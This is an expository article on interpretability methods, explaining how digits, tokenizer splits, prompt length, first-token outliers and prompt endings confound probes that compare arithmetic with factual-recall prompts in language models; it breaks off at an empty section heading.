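# Surface-form confounds when comparing arithmetic and factual-recall prompts in language models

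## What comparing arithmetic with factual prompts is meant to show

Interpretability researchers study how a large language model gets from a question to its answer. One standard experiment compares questions that require a calculation with questions that require recalling a fact. Researchers record the model's internal numbers on both kinds, and if the numbers separate cleanly into two groups, they usually conclude that the model computes the answers to one kind and retrieves the answers to the other. But arithmetic and trivia questions also look different on the page, and that difference can affect the internal numbers however the model goes on to produce its answer.

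Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, illustrate the contrast with two prompts, "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" and "What is the capital city of the USA?" A person has to work out the one and remember the other. But the prompts differ in plenty of other ways:

| Property | (5+2)*3 | Capital of the USA |
|---|---|---|
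| Digits | three | none |
| Operators and brackets | four | none |
| Strings between spaces | six | eight |
| Characters | 30 | 36 |
| Just before the question mark | a digit | a name in capitals |
| Subject | mathematics | geography |
| Expected answer | a number | a place name |
| Exact wording in training text | probably rare | probably very common |
| Material for the answer | all in the prompt | only in the model's parameters |
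| Steps | an addition, then a multiplication | one look-up |

The last two rows nearly restate the contrast between calculating and retrieving. The rows above them would still hold if the model handled both prompts in exactly the same way. These two prompts are also fairly well matched, since both open with "What is the" and end in a question mark. The sets that Hong and colleagues went on to compare consist of existing benchmark questions, which have far less in common.

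If 7 × 3 = 21 appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, the model may recall that last step instead of calculating it. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define retrieval as recalling information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving it through intermediate operations such as inference, calculation or comparison. They note that most tasks need both, so their labels describe which one dominates.

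### From a prompt to a vector

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens: words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per token. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. For token $x_i$ at layer $l$, Hong and colleagues write

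$$h^{(l)}(x_i) = h^{(l-1)}(x_i) + a^{(l)}(x_i) + m^{(l)}(x_i)$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

Each layer produces one activation per token of the prompt, so the experimenter must choose which one to use. The chosen position, called the read-out position, is usually the last token of the prompt. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt. The model also produces the first token of its answer from this position.

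Both reasons for using the last token's vector come with a drawback. Because the vector combines information from the whole prompt, it also reflects the prompt's digits and length. It reflects the coming answer too. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) describes how the last token's vector evolves, layer by layer, into a representation of the next token. In the upper layers, the two example prompts should therefore differ partly because a number comes next in one and a place name in the other.

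### Directions, probes and AUROC

The simplest way to compare two sets of activations is to average each set and subtract. With $D_A$ for the arithmetic prompts and $D_F$ for the factual ones, the mean-difference direction at layer $l$ is

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x \in D_A} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x \in D_F} h^{(l)}(x)$$

where $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at the read-out position. The result is an arrow that points from the centre of the factual cloud to the centre of the arithmetic cloud. To score a new prompt, the researcher projects its activation onto the arrow, which gives one number: high on the arithmetic side, low on the factual side.

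A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, but its weights come from training. The researcher gives the probe many labelled activations, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the probe predicts the labels correctly as often as possible.

AUROC measures how well either kind of score separates arithmetic prompts from factual ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen arithmetic prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen factual one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means every arithmetic prompt scores higher than every factual one.

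### What researchers want from the comparison

The most ambitious use of this comparison is to search for a "reasoning" direction. Hong and colleagues hypothesised that a single linear feature moves a model between a mode that generalises and one that relies on memory. They report that their direction separates the two kinds of question and that adding or removing it changes performance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a direction to train models by reinforcement learning. In ordinary training of this sort, the model writes several responses to a problem, a checker gives each one +1 or −1, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. The paper's method, DiRL, first projects each response's average activation onto the direction. A response on the reasoning side gets a bonus, which grows the more its effect on the model differs from that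 of the other reasoning-side responses. A response on the memorisation side gets a deduction, which grows with its distance from the reasoning-side responses. Two correct answers can therefore get different rewards if they fall on different sides.

If the direction mostly tracks mathematical-looking text, DiRL rewards the model for producing such text. Xia and colleagues tried to guard against this by drawing each side from several sources and including mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated as memory-heavy on the memory side. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, DiRL raised the first-try accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 68.5 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent for the standard method. This gain doesn't establish that the direction represents reasoning, because the training recipe could work even if the direction represented something else.

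A more modest aim is to find the parts of a model that do each job. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for layers, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) and single neurons that specialise in recall or reasoning. They reported that 74 per cent of heads showed a significant preference. They describe their generated prompts as matched in surface form, but their example of recall, "What is the capital of France?", has six words, while its reasoning partner has 17. The longer prompt contains the statements that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, followed by a question about the continent, so it also contains its own answer. Any of these differences could contribute to a head's measured preference.

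Factual prompts can also serve as a control. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, switches off attention heads one at a time and looks for heads whose loss hurts arithmetic more than it hurts any other task. Each head's score is the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. If factual recall were the only other task, a head that only handles digits would be mistaken for an arithmetic head. Quirke's comparison tasks also include digit properties, dates and clock times, so this mistake is much less likely.

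Comparing kinds of prompt can also test an interpretability method. A new measure of a model's internal activity looks more useful if it differs between tasks that should need different processing. Ali and colleagues track how uncertain a model's provisional next-token prediction is at each layer. They find profiles characteristic of the type of task, but also of the output format (a poem, a scientific piece, a chat log), so one measure can respond to both. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) compares how sharply a prompt's path through the layers bends. In GPT-2, the average curvature is 0.61 for analogies and 0.78 for multi-step reasoning. But an example analogy is the eight-word fragment "king is to queen as man is to", while an example of multi-step reasoning has three sentences and twice as many words. The gap might therefore come from either the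 reasoning or the extra sentences.

### One sum, three unknowns

The problem behind all these cases fits in a line of algebra. At a fixed layer, write the activation on a prompt as

$$h(x) = c + s(x) + t(x) + p(x)$$

where $c$ is common to all prompts, $s$ is the contribution of surface form, $t$ that of subject matter (including the kind of answer the subject calls for), and $p$ that of processing type. Real models need not be this tidy, since the effect of digits may depend on what the model does with them, but the simplification only makes the experimenter's job easier. Average over each prompt set, subtract, and the constant drops out:

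$$d = \Delta s + \Delta t + \Delta p$$

The experiment measures $d$ but none of the terms on the right. Suppose the two sets lie ten units apart along some axis. That distance is consistent with processing type contributing all ten units, three, or none. It is also consistent with processing type contributing minus two, and surface form and subject matter together contributing twelve.

Using more prompts does not help. Averaging cancels a property that varies in the same way within both sets. For example, if half the prompts in each set begin with "What is" and half with "Give", the opening words cancel out of the difference. Digits do not cancel when every arithmetic prompt has them and hardly any factual prompt does. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the three terms, but does not show how much each term contributes. Adding the direction back into the model and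 watching what changes does not help either, at least not by itself, because that adds all three terms at once.

Further prompt sets can separate the combined effect of the differences between arithmetic and factual prompts by changing one property while holding the others fixed, up to a fully crossed design with every combination. Wang and colleagues had a small confound of this kind in their own probing, where knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy benchmarks used different prompt templates. They acknowledge that task and template therefore varied together, and they ran every benchmark under both templates.

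Hong and colleagues address the worry that their direction reflects "superficial lexical patterns" by noting that it separates the two kinds of question across task formats, subjects and languages. This is evidence against features specific to one language or layout, but much weaker evidence against digits or length, because a translated word problem keeps its numbers and usually stays long.

### Why a perfect score does not help

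A probe can classify prompts accurately without detecting calculation, because training favours any feature that predicts the label, and in the basic comparison the presence of a digit predicts the label "arithmetic" about as well as calculation does. The usual checks don't rule this out. Testing on held-out prompts guards against a probe that has memorised its training examples, but the held-out arithmetic prompts contain digits too. Retraining on shuffled labels shows whether the procedure can separate the prompts even when the labels are meaningless, but not which of several genuine differences produced the original separation.

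The depth at which the two sets of prompts become separable hints at what separates them. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared mathematics problems with trivia questions in Qwen3-0.6B, and the mean-difference direction already separated them with an AUROC of about 0.992 in the earliest layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) follows sums such as 143 + 81 through the layers by translating the residual stream into words after each update. It reports that models recognise the task in early layers and generate the correct output late. The experiments differ, so the comparison is loose, but a nearly complete separation in the earliest layers is hard to attribute to a finished calculation. Vocabulary could produce it, and so could a representation that a sum is coming. Nabi claims no more than this, and notes that the labels remain tied to vocabulary and domain.

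One of Nabi's inferences seems too strong. The single direction sorted the prompts as well as a probe with access to all 1,024 numbers, which Nabi takes as evidence against length, topic and format each having a direction of their own. But both methods sorted every prompt correctly, so further directions could not have improved the score, however many there were. The subtraction would also yield a single direction if the prompts differed in ten separate ways.

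A probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Quirke treats this as a separate question, since a task label may be readable from an attention head that doesn't use it. A high AUROC therefore doesn't establish which difference between the prompts the probe detected, or whether that difference affects the answer.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give the clearest example, though they compare three kinds of reasoning rather than arithmetic and facts. They took deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0, inductive questions from ARC-Challenge, and abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation, from αNLI. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A second probe, trained to identify the benchmark, also reached 100 per cent, which was almost inevitable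 because the two sets of labels group the questions identically.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove benchmark identity, number of answer options and response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3, and they concluded that format accounted for the entire separation. The result does not support so strong a conclusion. Because the benchmark and reasoning labels coincide, removing everything linearly associated with one also removes everything linearly associated with the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did reason in three distinct ways. All the deductive questions in their set came from LogiQA, for example, so regression could not separate the effect of deductive reasoning from that of the benchmark.

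## Digit tokens and the way tokenizers split numbers

Digits change the activations as soon as the model reads the prompt, which could explain why Nabi's direction separated mathematics problems from trivia so early in the network.

### From the digit to the read-out position

Every model assigns a vector, called an embedding, to each token in its vocabulary. At layer 0, before any attention module or MLP has run, a token's residual stream is its embedding. (Some older models also add a vector for the token's position, but Llama and Qwen do not.) The token "7" therefore starts with the same vector in "7 + 5 =" as in "Who flew on Apollo 7?"

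If the arithmetic prompts end in "=" and the factual ones in "?", their vectors at the last token differ from layer 0 onward, and a probe reading that position can reach an AUROC of 1.0 without detecting any digits. If every prompt ends in "?", the layer 0 vectors at that position are identical and the AUROC at that layer is exactly 0.5.

Attention can then bring the digits in. Take the simplest case, one attention head that attends equally to all $T$ tokens of the prompt. It adds to the last token's vector

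$$a(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} W e(x_j)$$

where $e(x_j)$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $W$ is the matrix that the head applies to everything it copies. Suppose that along some direction $u$, a token made of digits scores one unit higher than any other token. A prompt with $k$ such tokens then scores

$$u \cdot a(x) = c + \frac{k}{T}$$

where $c$ is the score of a prompt without digits. Every prompt with a digit now scores above every prompt without one, so the AUROC is 1.0 after a single attention module, and the model hasn't added anything up. Real heads don't attend so evenly and real embeddings aren't so tidy. But a probe has a thousand or more dimensions in which to look for a direction that works nearly as well.

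In experiments on real models, the operands can also be decoded at the read-out position well before the answer can. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, three-digit sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign. At layer 5 of 26, their probes recovered each of the six operand digits with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on the first digit of the result rose gradually with depth and levelled off at around 92 per cent only in the last four or five layers. The operand probes were small neural networks, so a linear probe might be worse at identifying the digits, though detecting that digits are present is far easier.

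Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found a similar order in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Linear probes could distinguish sums of the form a + b, b + a and a + a in early layers. Probes for the sum itself stayed close to chance through layer 8 and reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy only from layer 19. Yan describes the early result as recognition of the formula's structure, but telling a + b from b + a also requires comparing the operands, because a was always the larger number.

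Information that a probe can read in early layers may reach the answer through later layers. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* that in GPT-J, an older open model, the attention modules with the largest effect on the answer were in layers 11 to 18.

### How models represent numbers

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes when adding seven numbers. Its wrong totals were usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that stored each number as a noisy quantity should instead be off by one or two, so Levy and Geva suspected that the model stores the digits separately.

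To test this, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 2,000, one at a time and with no other text, and trained a probe for each digit. The probe maps the activation to a point on a circle. In base $b$, the target for digit $t$ is

$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right]$$

so in base 10 the digits sit like the hours on a ten-hour clock, with 9 next to 0. On held-out numbers, averaged over layer 3 and above, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Base 5 managed 67 and 72 per cent, and the other bases stayed below 20. A probe that tried to read off the whole number at once succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

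Mistral 7B receives each digit as a separate token, so it is natural for it to encode numbers digit by digit. Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token, but it has evidently learned which digits the number contains, and it uses them at least in part. Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and moved the point for one digit halfway round the circle at layer 3. Doing this to the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half.

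Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns in number embeddings that repeat along the number line with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These patterns appeared in every pretrained model they examined, including word embeddings much older than today's language models. A period of 10 means that the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 have something in common. It doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the last digit. An LSTM (an older type of network) had strong periodic patterns, but probes on it still performed at chance. In a small transformer trained on ordinary web text, probes scored 96 for telling odd from even and 85 for the last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

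Fu and colleagues then trained the same transformer with its attention restricted so that no two numbers could interact. This kept it from learning from numbers that appear together, including those in written-out sums. The scores fell to 86 for odd or even and 45 for the last digit. A good part of the digit code therefore comes from the words that surround single numbers in prose.

A number's size also affects how a model represents it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in short sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and measured the distances between their activations. The distances followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic difference explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation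 in distance, while the plain difference explained 14 to 32 per cent.

Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but subordinate to magnitude, because log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variance and the number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent. This comparison is weak evidence about the clock-like code, which depends on which digits a number contains rather than how many. A code for the last digit would also have been very hard to detect, because the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards all end in zero except the number 15. The magnitude and clock-like codes can coexist, and a probe trained on arithmetic and factual prompts could use either.

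### Numbers in factual prompts

None of these codes requires a calculation. Levy and Geva's probes worked on bare numbers, Cacioli's sentences included no task, and Fu and colleagues' model learned much of its code from prose. A year, population or flight number in a factual question uses the same embedding table as an operand, so it should trigger the same codes, at least in the early layers.

In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) asked four Llama and Qwen models for facts such as a place's area or a person's birth year. Each target question came after eight solved questions about other places or people. The researchers fitted a regression on separate prompts and used it to estimate a quantity from the activation at the final question mark. The estimate rose and fell with the average of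 the eight irrelevant answers, even after they controlled for the true answer. The numbers in the prompt therefore shifted a number-related signal at the position where most researchers take their measurements, even though the task required no calculation.

Some factual prompts carry numerical content that a search for digits would miss. For questions such as "What is the area of Texas?", Takagi and colleagues read a quantity from Llama 3.1 8B's last token that had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the true value. When the prompt was only a name, such as "Texas", the correlation was still 0.74.

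Factual prompts that contain numbers, such as "Apollo 7", are a useful control because a direction that represents calculation should not respond to them. If they score close to the arithmetic prompts, the direction is tracking numbers. Including numbers in both sets doesn't fully match them, however. If the operands run from 1 to 300 and the factual numbers are mostly recent years, the sets still differ in magnitude, and Cacioli's results suggest that this difference is easy to detect.

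### Three ways to split a number

So far we have treated a number as a single unit, but models can receive it as several tokens, and the split varies between models. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Without special rules for numbers, this method gives a common string of digits its own token and splits a rare one into pieces determined by the learned merges. Many newer tokenizers add such rules.

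| How the tokenizer treats digits | Models | Tokens for "1234" |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | Qwen, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, the first Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 |
| Chunks of up to three, from the left | Llama 3, GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight models | 123 · 4 |
| Merges learned from text | GPT-J | depends on which strings were frequent |

Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J. They drew operands from 1 to 300 because GPT-J's tokenizer splits larger integers into several tokens. They also required the answer to fall in this range, so every number in the problem was one token. The same operands would take one to three tokens each in Qwen.

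The split also affects how hard the sum is. Tokenizers like Llama 3's split "1234" into 123 and 4, so in "1234 + 567" the chunk 123 stands for 1,230 while the chunk 567 stands for 567. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cutting from the left lowered accuracy, while cutting from the right or into single digits raised it. Adding a comma has a similar effect to cutting from the right, because "1,234" becomes 1, a comma and 234. Large numbers often have commas in factual text but usually don't in generated sums, so the two sets can contain different number tokens for the same quantities.

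Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, show how differently current tokenizers split the expression 922,436.38 + 4,359. Not counting spaces, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split it into 9 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro into 16. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they could give only the total, 12 tokens, because Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer. The missing detail matters little for the experiments described here, since outsiders can't read the activations of closed models.

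### One sum under two tokenizers

Llama 3 and Qwen3 are convenient for a worked example because their tokenizers treat English words in much the same way and differ mainly in how they split digits. Both attach a space to the word or symbol after it, but keep a space before a digit as a separate token. In the table, ␣ stands for a space, and the counts exclude the start-of-text marker that Llama 3 adds.

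| Prompt | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 + 5678 = | 123 · 4 · ␣+ · ␣ · 567 · 8 · ␣= | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · ␣+ · ␣ · 5 · 6 · 7 · 8 · ␣= |
| Number of tokens | 7 | 11 |
| one thousand two hundred thirty four plus five thousand six hundred seventy eight equals | 14 | 14 |

The last row assumes one token per word, which is the minimum and very likely correct for words this common. Writing the sum in words removes every digit, but it doubles the prompt's length in Llama 3, while adding only three tokens in Qwen3. In Llama 3, using the word version therefore replaces a difference in digits with a difference in length.

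Rewriting numerals as words does not remove the digit code either. Levy and Geva trained probes only on numerals, then tested them on the words "zero" to "fifty". In the best layer of Llama 3 8B, layer 14, the probes still identified 68.6 per cent of the numbers. By the middle of the network, the representations of "twenty-two" and "22" have a good deal in common. A direction that responds to both may therefore still be a number direction, even if it passes a test without digits.

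Operand size changes the token count as well. If both operands have $d$ digits, a prompt of the form "a + b =" has $2\lceil d/3\rceil + 3$ tokens in Llama 3, where the brackets mean rounding up, and $2d + 3$ in Qwen3:

| Digits per operand | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 15 |

Llama 3's prompts all have the same length in tokens when the operands are below 1,000. In Qwen3, each extra digit adds a token and usually makes the sum harder, so a probe that seems to detect harder calculations may be detecting prompt length instead.

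Differences in how tokenizers split numbers can also undo a length match between the two sets. "What is the capital city of France?" has eight tokens in both models. "What is 123 + 567?" also has eight in Llama 3, but it has twelve in Qwen3. An experiment that matched these prompts for Llama 3 and was then repeated on Qwen3 would have a length confound only in Qwen3. The share of digit tokens, $k/T$ in the earlier formula, also doubles, from 2 in 8 to 6 in 12. A larger separation in Qwen3 would therefore not be evidence that Qwen3 distinguishes more sharply between calculation and recall.

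Sometimes the tokenizer alters the calculation itself. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) illustrates this with 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 as a single token, so it needs the whole result at the equals sign. Gemma 2 only has to produce the 5 there and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later steps. The activation at the read-out position therefore belongs to a different task in each model, although the prompt and the correct answer are the same. In the earlier equation, the tokenizer changes both the processing term $p$ and the surface term $s$, and no rewording of the factual prompts can correct for this.

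### Operators, spaces and rare symbols

Plus signs, multiplication signs and equals signs can also distinguish arithmetic prompts from trivia questions, where they are rare. Attention can copy their embeddings to the last token, as it can with digits. Replacing "+" with "plus" only substitutes another token that the factual set lacks. Any token that appears throughout one set and never in the other can take the place of a digit in the formula above.

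Trailing spaces are easier to overlook. Yan's prompts have the form "Calculate: 327+471 = " and end in a space, which is also the read-out position. In Llama 3, a single space before a word merges with that word, so a space on its own usually means that a number comes next. The activation at this token may reflect that prediction before the model has processed the sum. Adding a space to the end of the factual prompts makes the last tokens identical, but it also gives those prompts an ending that was rare in training, because the space would normally be part of the answer token, as in "␣Paris".

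A single unusual symbol can also take up several tokens. Some countries separate thousands with a thin space, which Gemini 2.5 Pro turns into three tokens, one for each byte of the character. A sum written this way can therefore be several tokens longer than another that looks the same length.

Rewriting a sum in a rare numeral script, such as Khmer or Tamil, removes the familiar digit tokens but keeps the calculation the same. Reddy and colleagues tested four large models on 336 sums in 20 such scripts, and average accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87 per cent compared with ordinary digits. Accuracy was lower for scripts that needed more tokens per digit, but every script in their statistical analysis had lower accuracy than ordinary digits even after they controlled for this. When a model gets most of the rewritten sums wrong, a change in its activations could mean either that the direction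 depended on familiar digits or that the model no longer carried out the calculation.

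## Prompt length, formatting and answer position

Arithmetic and factual prompts rarely have the same number of tokens, whichever tokenizer the model uses. A bare sum may have five tokens, a word problem may have a hundred, and most trivia questions fall in between. These differences in length affect the activations even in models without explicit positional encodings.

### How length reaches the last token

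Llama and Qwen track word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with each token's position. When attention compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and this depends on how far apart they are. Models can still distinguish a word at position 50 from one at position 100, even though in principle only the surrounding words should reveal the difference. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) trace this position information to two sources in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*

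One is the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{i} e^{\ell_{ik}}}$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ measures how well the two tokens match. Numbering starts at 0, so the sum has one term for the first token and $i+1$ terms for token $i$. Every extra token adds a term, which leaves each earlier token with a smaller share of the attention even if the matches stay the same.

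Suppose again that a head attends equally to all $T$ tokens, and that every prompt begins with the same start-of-text token, which scores 1 along some direction while all other tokens score 0. The head then adds $1/T$ to the last token's score, or 0.125 for an 8-token prompt and 0.083 for a 12-token one. A probe could recover the prompt's length from this number. The same four-token difference changes the score by less than 0.0001 between prompts of 208 and 212 tokens. Small differences in length therefore matter most in short prompts, which include most arithmetic prompts.

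*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found that a probe could estimate each token's position from its activation, even in models with no positional encodings. The positional information built up over the first few layers. The paper conjectures that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens came before.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention scores a token's position explains once distance is accounted for. In Llama-3.2-3B, this extra share was about 0.30 for the first five positions, 0.08 for the next seven, 0.03 for the thirteen after that, and 0.003 beyond position 200. When they let every token attend to the whole prompt, so that the sum in the attention formula had the same number of terms at every position, the share for the first five positions fell to 0.11. This drop only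 approximates the effect of the varying number of terms, because removing the mask from a model trained with it changes other things too. The study measured attention scores, so it doesn't show how well a probe at the last token could tell a 7-token prompt from an 11-token one.

The other source is the residual stream, particularly at the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation depends only on which token it is. Every Llama prompt begins with the same start-of-text token, and Ruscio and colleagues found that its activation did not vary between prompts. Qwen2.5 adds no such token, so the first token comes from the prompt itself. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B 300 prompts that differed only in the first token and measured the output of attention heads at position 64. The identity of the first token explained 91 and 86 per cent of the variation along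 the main axis of output for two heads in layer 5, but only 17 per cent for a third head.

If the arithmetic prompts begin with "Calculate" and the factual ones with "Who", a Qwen model can carry that difference to the read-out position long before it has computed any answer. A chat template prevents this because every prompt then starts with the same marker.

Subtracting a single direction that encodes length may not remove the effect of prompt length. Ruscio and colleagues tried something similar in Llama-3.2-1B. They removed the single direction that best predicted position, and the position effect in the attention scores fell by only 3 per cent. Switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17 per cent. Position information seems to be spread over many directions, so removing one probably leaves most of it in place.

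### How averaging over tokens adds length again

Some researchers average the activations of all the prompt's tokens instead of reading only the last one. Dividing by the number of tokens looks like a correction for length. It would work reasonably well if the tokens were all of similar size, but the first token is usually an extreme outlier. The average splits into two parts,

$$\bar{h}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,h_1 + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\bar{h}_{\text{rest}}$$

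where $h_1$ is the first token's activation and $\bar{h}_{\text{rest}}$ the average of the others. Suppose the first token has a size of 1,000 and every other token a size of 10. (These numbers are invented.) The first token contributes about 167 to the average of a 6-token prompt and about 17 to that of a 60-token prompt. The other tokens can add or subtract 10 at most. Every short prompt therefore scores higher along the first token's direction than every long one, and if the sums are short and the factual prompts long, the AUROC is 1.0.

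Real values are less extreme but still large. Ruscio and colleagues measured a size of 593 for the first token in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, around 14 times the typical size of later tokens, which is about 42. When a prompt's tokens are averaged, the first token would contribute 99 to the average in a 6-token prompt and 10 in a 60-token prompt.

Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the outlier. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, after one particular layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction whatever the input. The outlier also doesn't depend on a special start token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models by putting the tokens of each model's vocabulary in first position. In every model, more than 98 per cent of those tokens became outliers. Dropping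 only start-of-text tokens therefore doesn't remove the outlier in a model that doesn't add one, because the outlier is then an ordinary word or digit.

In the same experiments, the outlier in Qwen3 8B appears at layer 7 of 36 and stays in the residual stream until it disappears in the last two layers. Averaging is therefore riskiest in the middle layers, where researchers often look for a reasoning direction.

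Dropping the first token may not be enough either. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) follows the eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models. The outliers are the word "Summer" and the first full stop. Unlike a one-line trivia question, a word problem with several sentences has a full stop in the middle, so the two sets can differ in the number of outliers as well as in length.

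The size of the effect also depends on the architecture. Some models use gated attention, in which a learned factor can reduce a head's output. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that the largest activation value was 17,536 in a model without gating and 378 in one with it. A result from averaged activations may therefore fail to carry over between two models because of their architectures rather than any difference in reasoning or recall.

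Small choices about which tokens to include can change a study's conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied mean-difference directions said to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Published descriptions of the method leave several choices open, such as which tokens to drop before averaging. Across 12 versions consistent with these descriptions, these choices explained 27.5 per cent of the variance in the score, more than any other single factor. Saving the prompts to a data file and reloading them also changed the line-break characters, so the tokenizer split the text differently and one of the main findings changed sign.

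### How the prompt ends

Reading only the last token avoids the averaging problem but makes the prompt's ending more important. Giving every prompt the same last token removes the difference at layer 0, but the prompts can still lead to different continuations:

| Last token | Example | Likely continuation in Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| = | 12 + 30 = | a space, then the number |
| is | The sum of 12 and 30 is | a space, then the number |
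| is | The capital of France is | "␣Paris", as a single token |
| ? | What is 12 + 30? | a line break, a space or the start of a sentence |
| Chat marker or line break | either question, in a chat template | the first word of a reply |

Although both prompts end in "is", Llama 3 has to predict a bare space next for the sum and a complete answer for the capital, because its tokenizer separates a digit from the space before it. A probe on the late layers could separate the prompts by this difference alone.

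Even when prompts end in the same token, the first attention module can already bring digits or names into that position, along with information about length. A chat template adds only a few tokens after the question, so a head that attends to recent punctuation can still find the "=" or "?". The shared token does provide a useful check on the setup, since any AUROC other than exactly 0.5 at layer 0 points to a mistake.

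It isn't always clear which token's activation a study used. Hong and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the user's turn, which they describe as the point where the model is about to produce its answer. In most chat templates, the markers that open the model's turn come between those two points. A replication that uses a different token from the original study could get different results from the same prompts.

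The instructions around a question also affect the measured direction. Noël wrapped a fixed set of tasks in six texts that announced a test and six that described ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairs of one test text and one ordinary-use text gave a mean-difference direction. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, or about 68 degrees apart. Using the last token instead of averaging gave similar values of 0.98 and 0.35.

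The effect is probably smaller when arithmetic and factual prompts share one instruction. Noël was studying the difference between the two texts, whereas a shared instruction cancels out when the two sets are compared, as long as the model treats it the same way in both. That condition can fail with an instruction like "Answer in one word", which hardly changes the reply to a trivia question but stops the model from writing out its working on a word problem.

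An instruction at the start of the prompt doesn't necessarily lose influence with distance. According to the mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the causal mask gives early tokens more influence with each additional attention layer, which counteracts RoPE's tendency to favour nearby tokens.

### Options, LaTeX and worked examples

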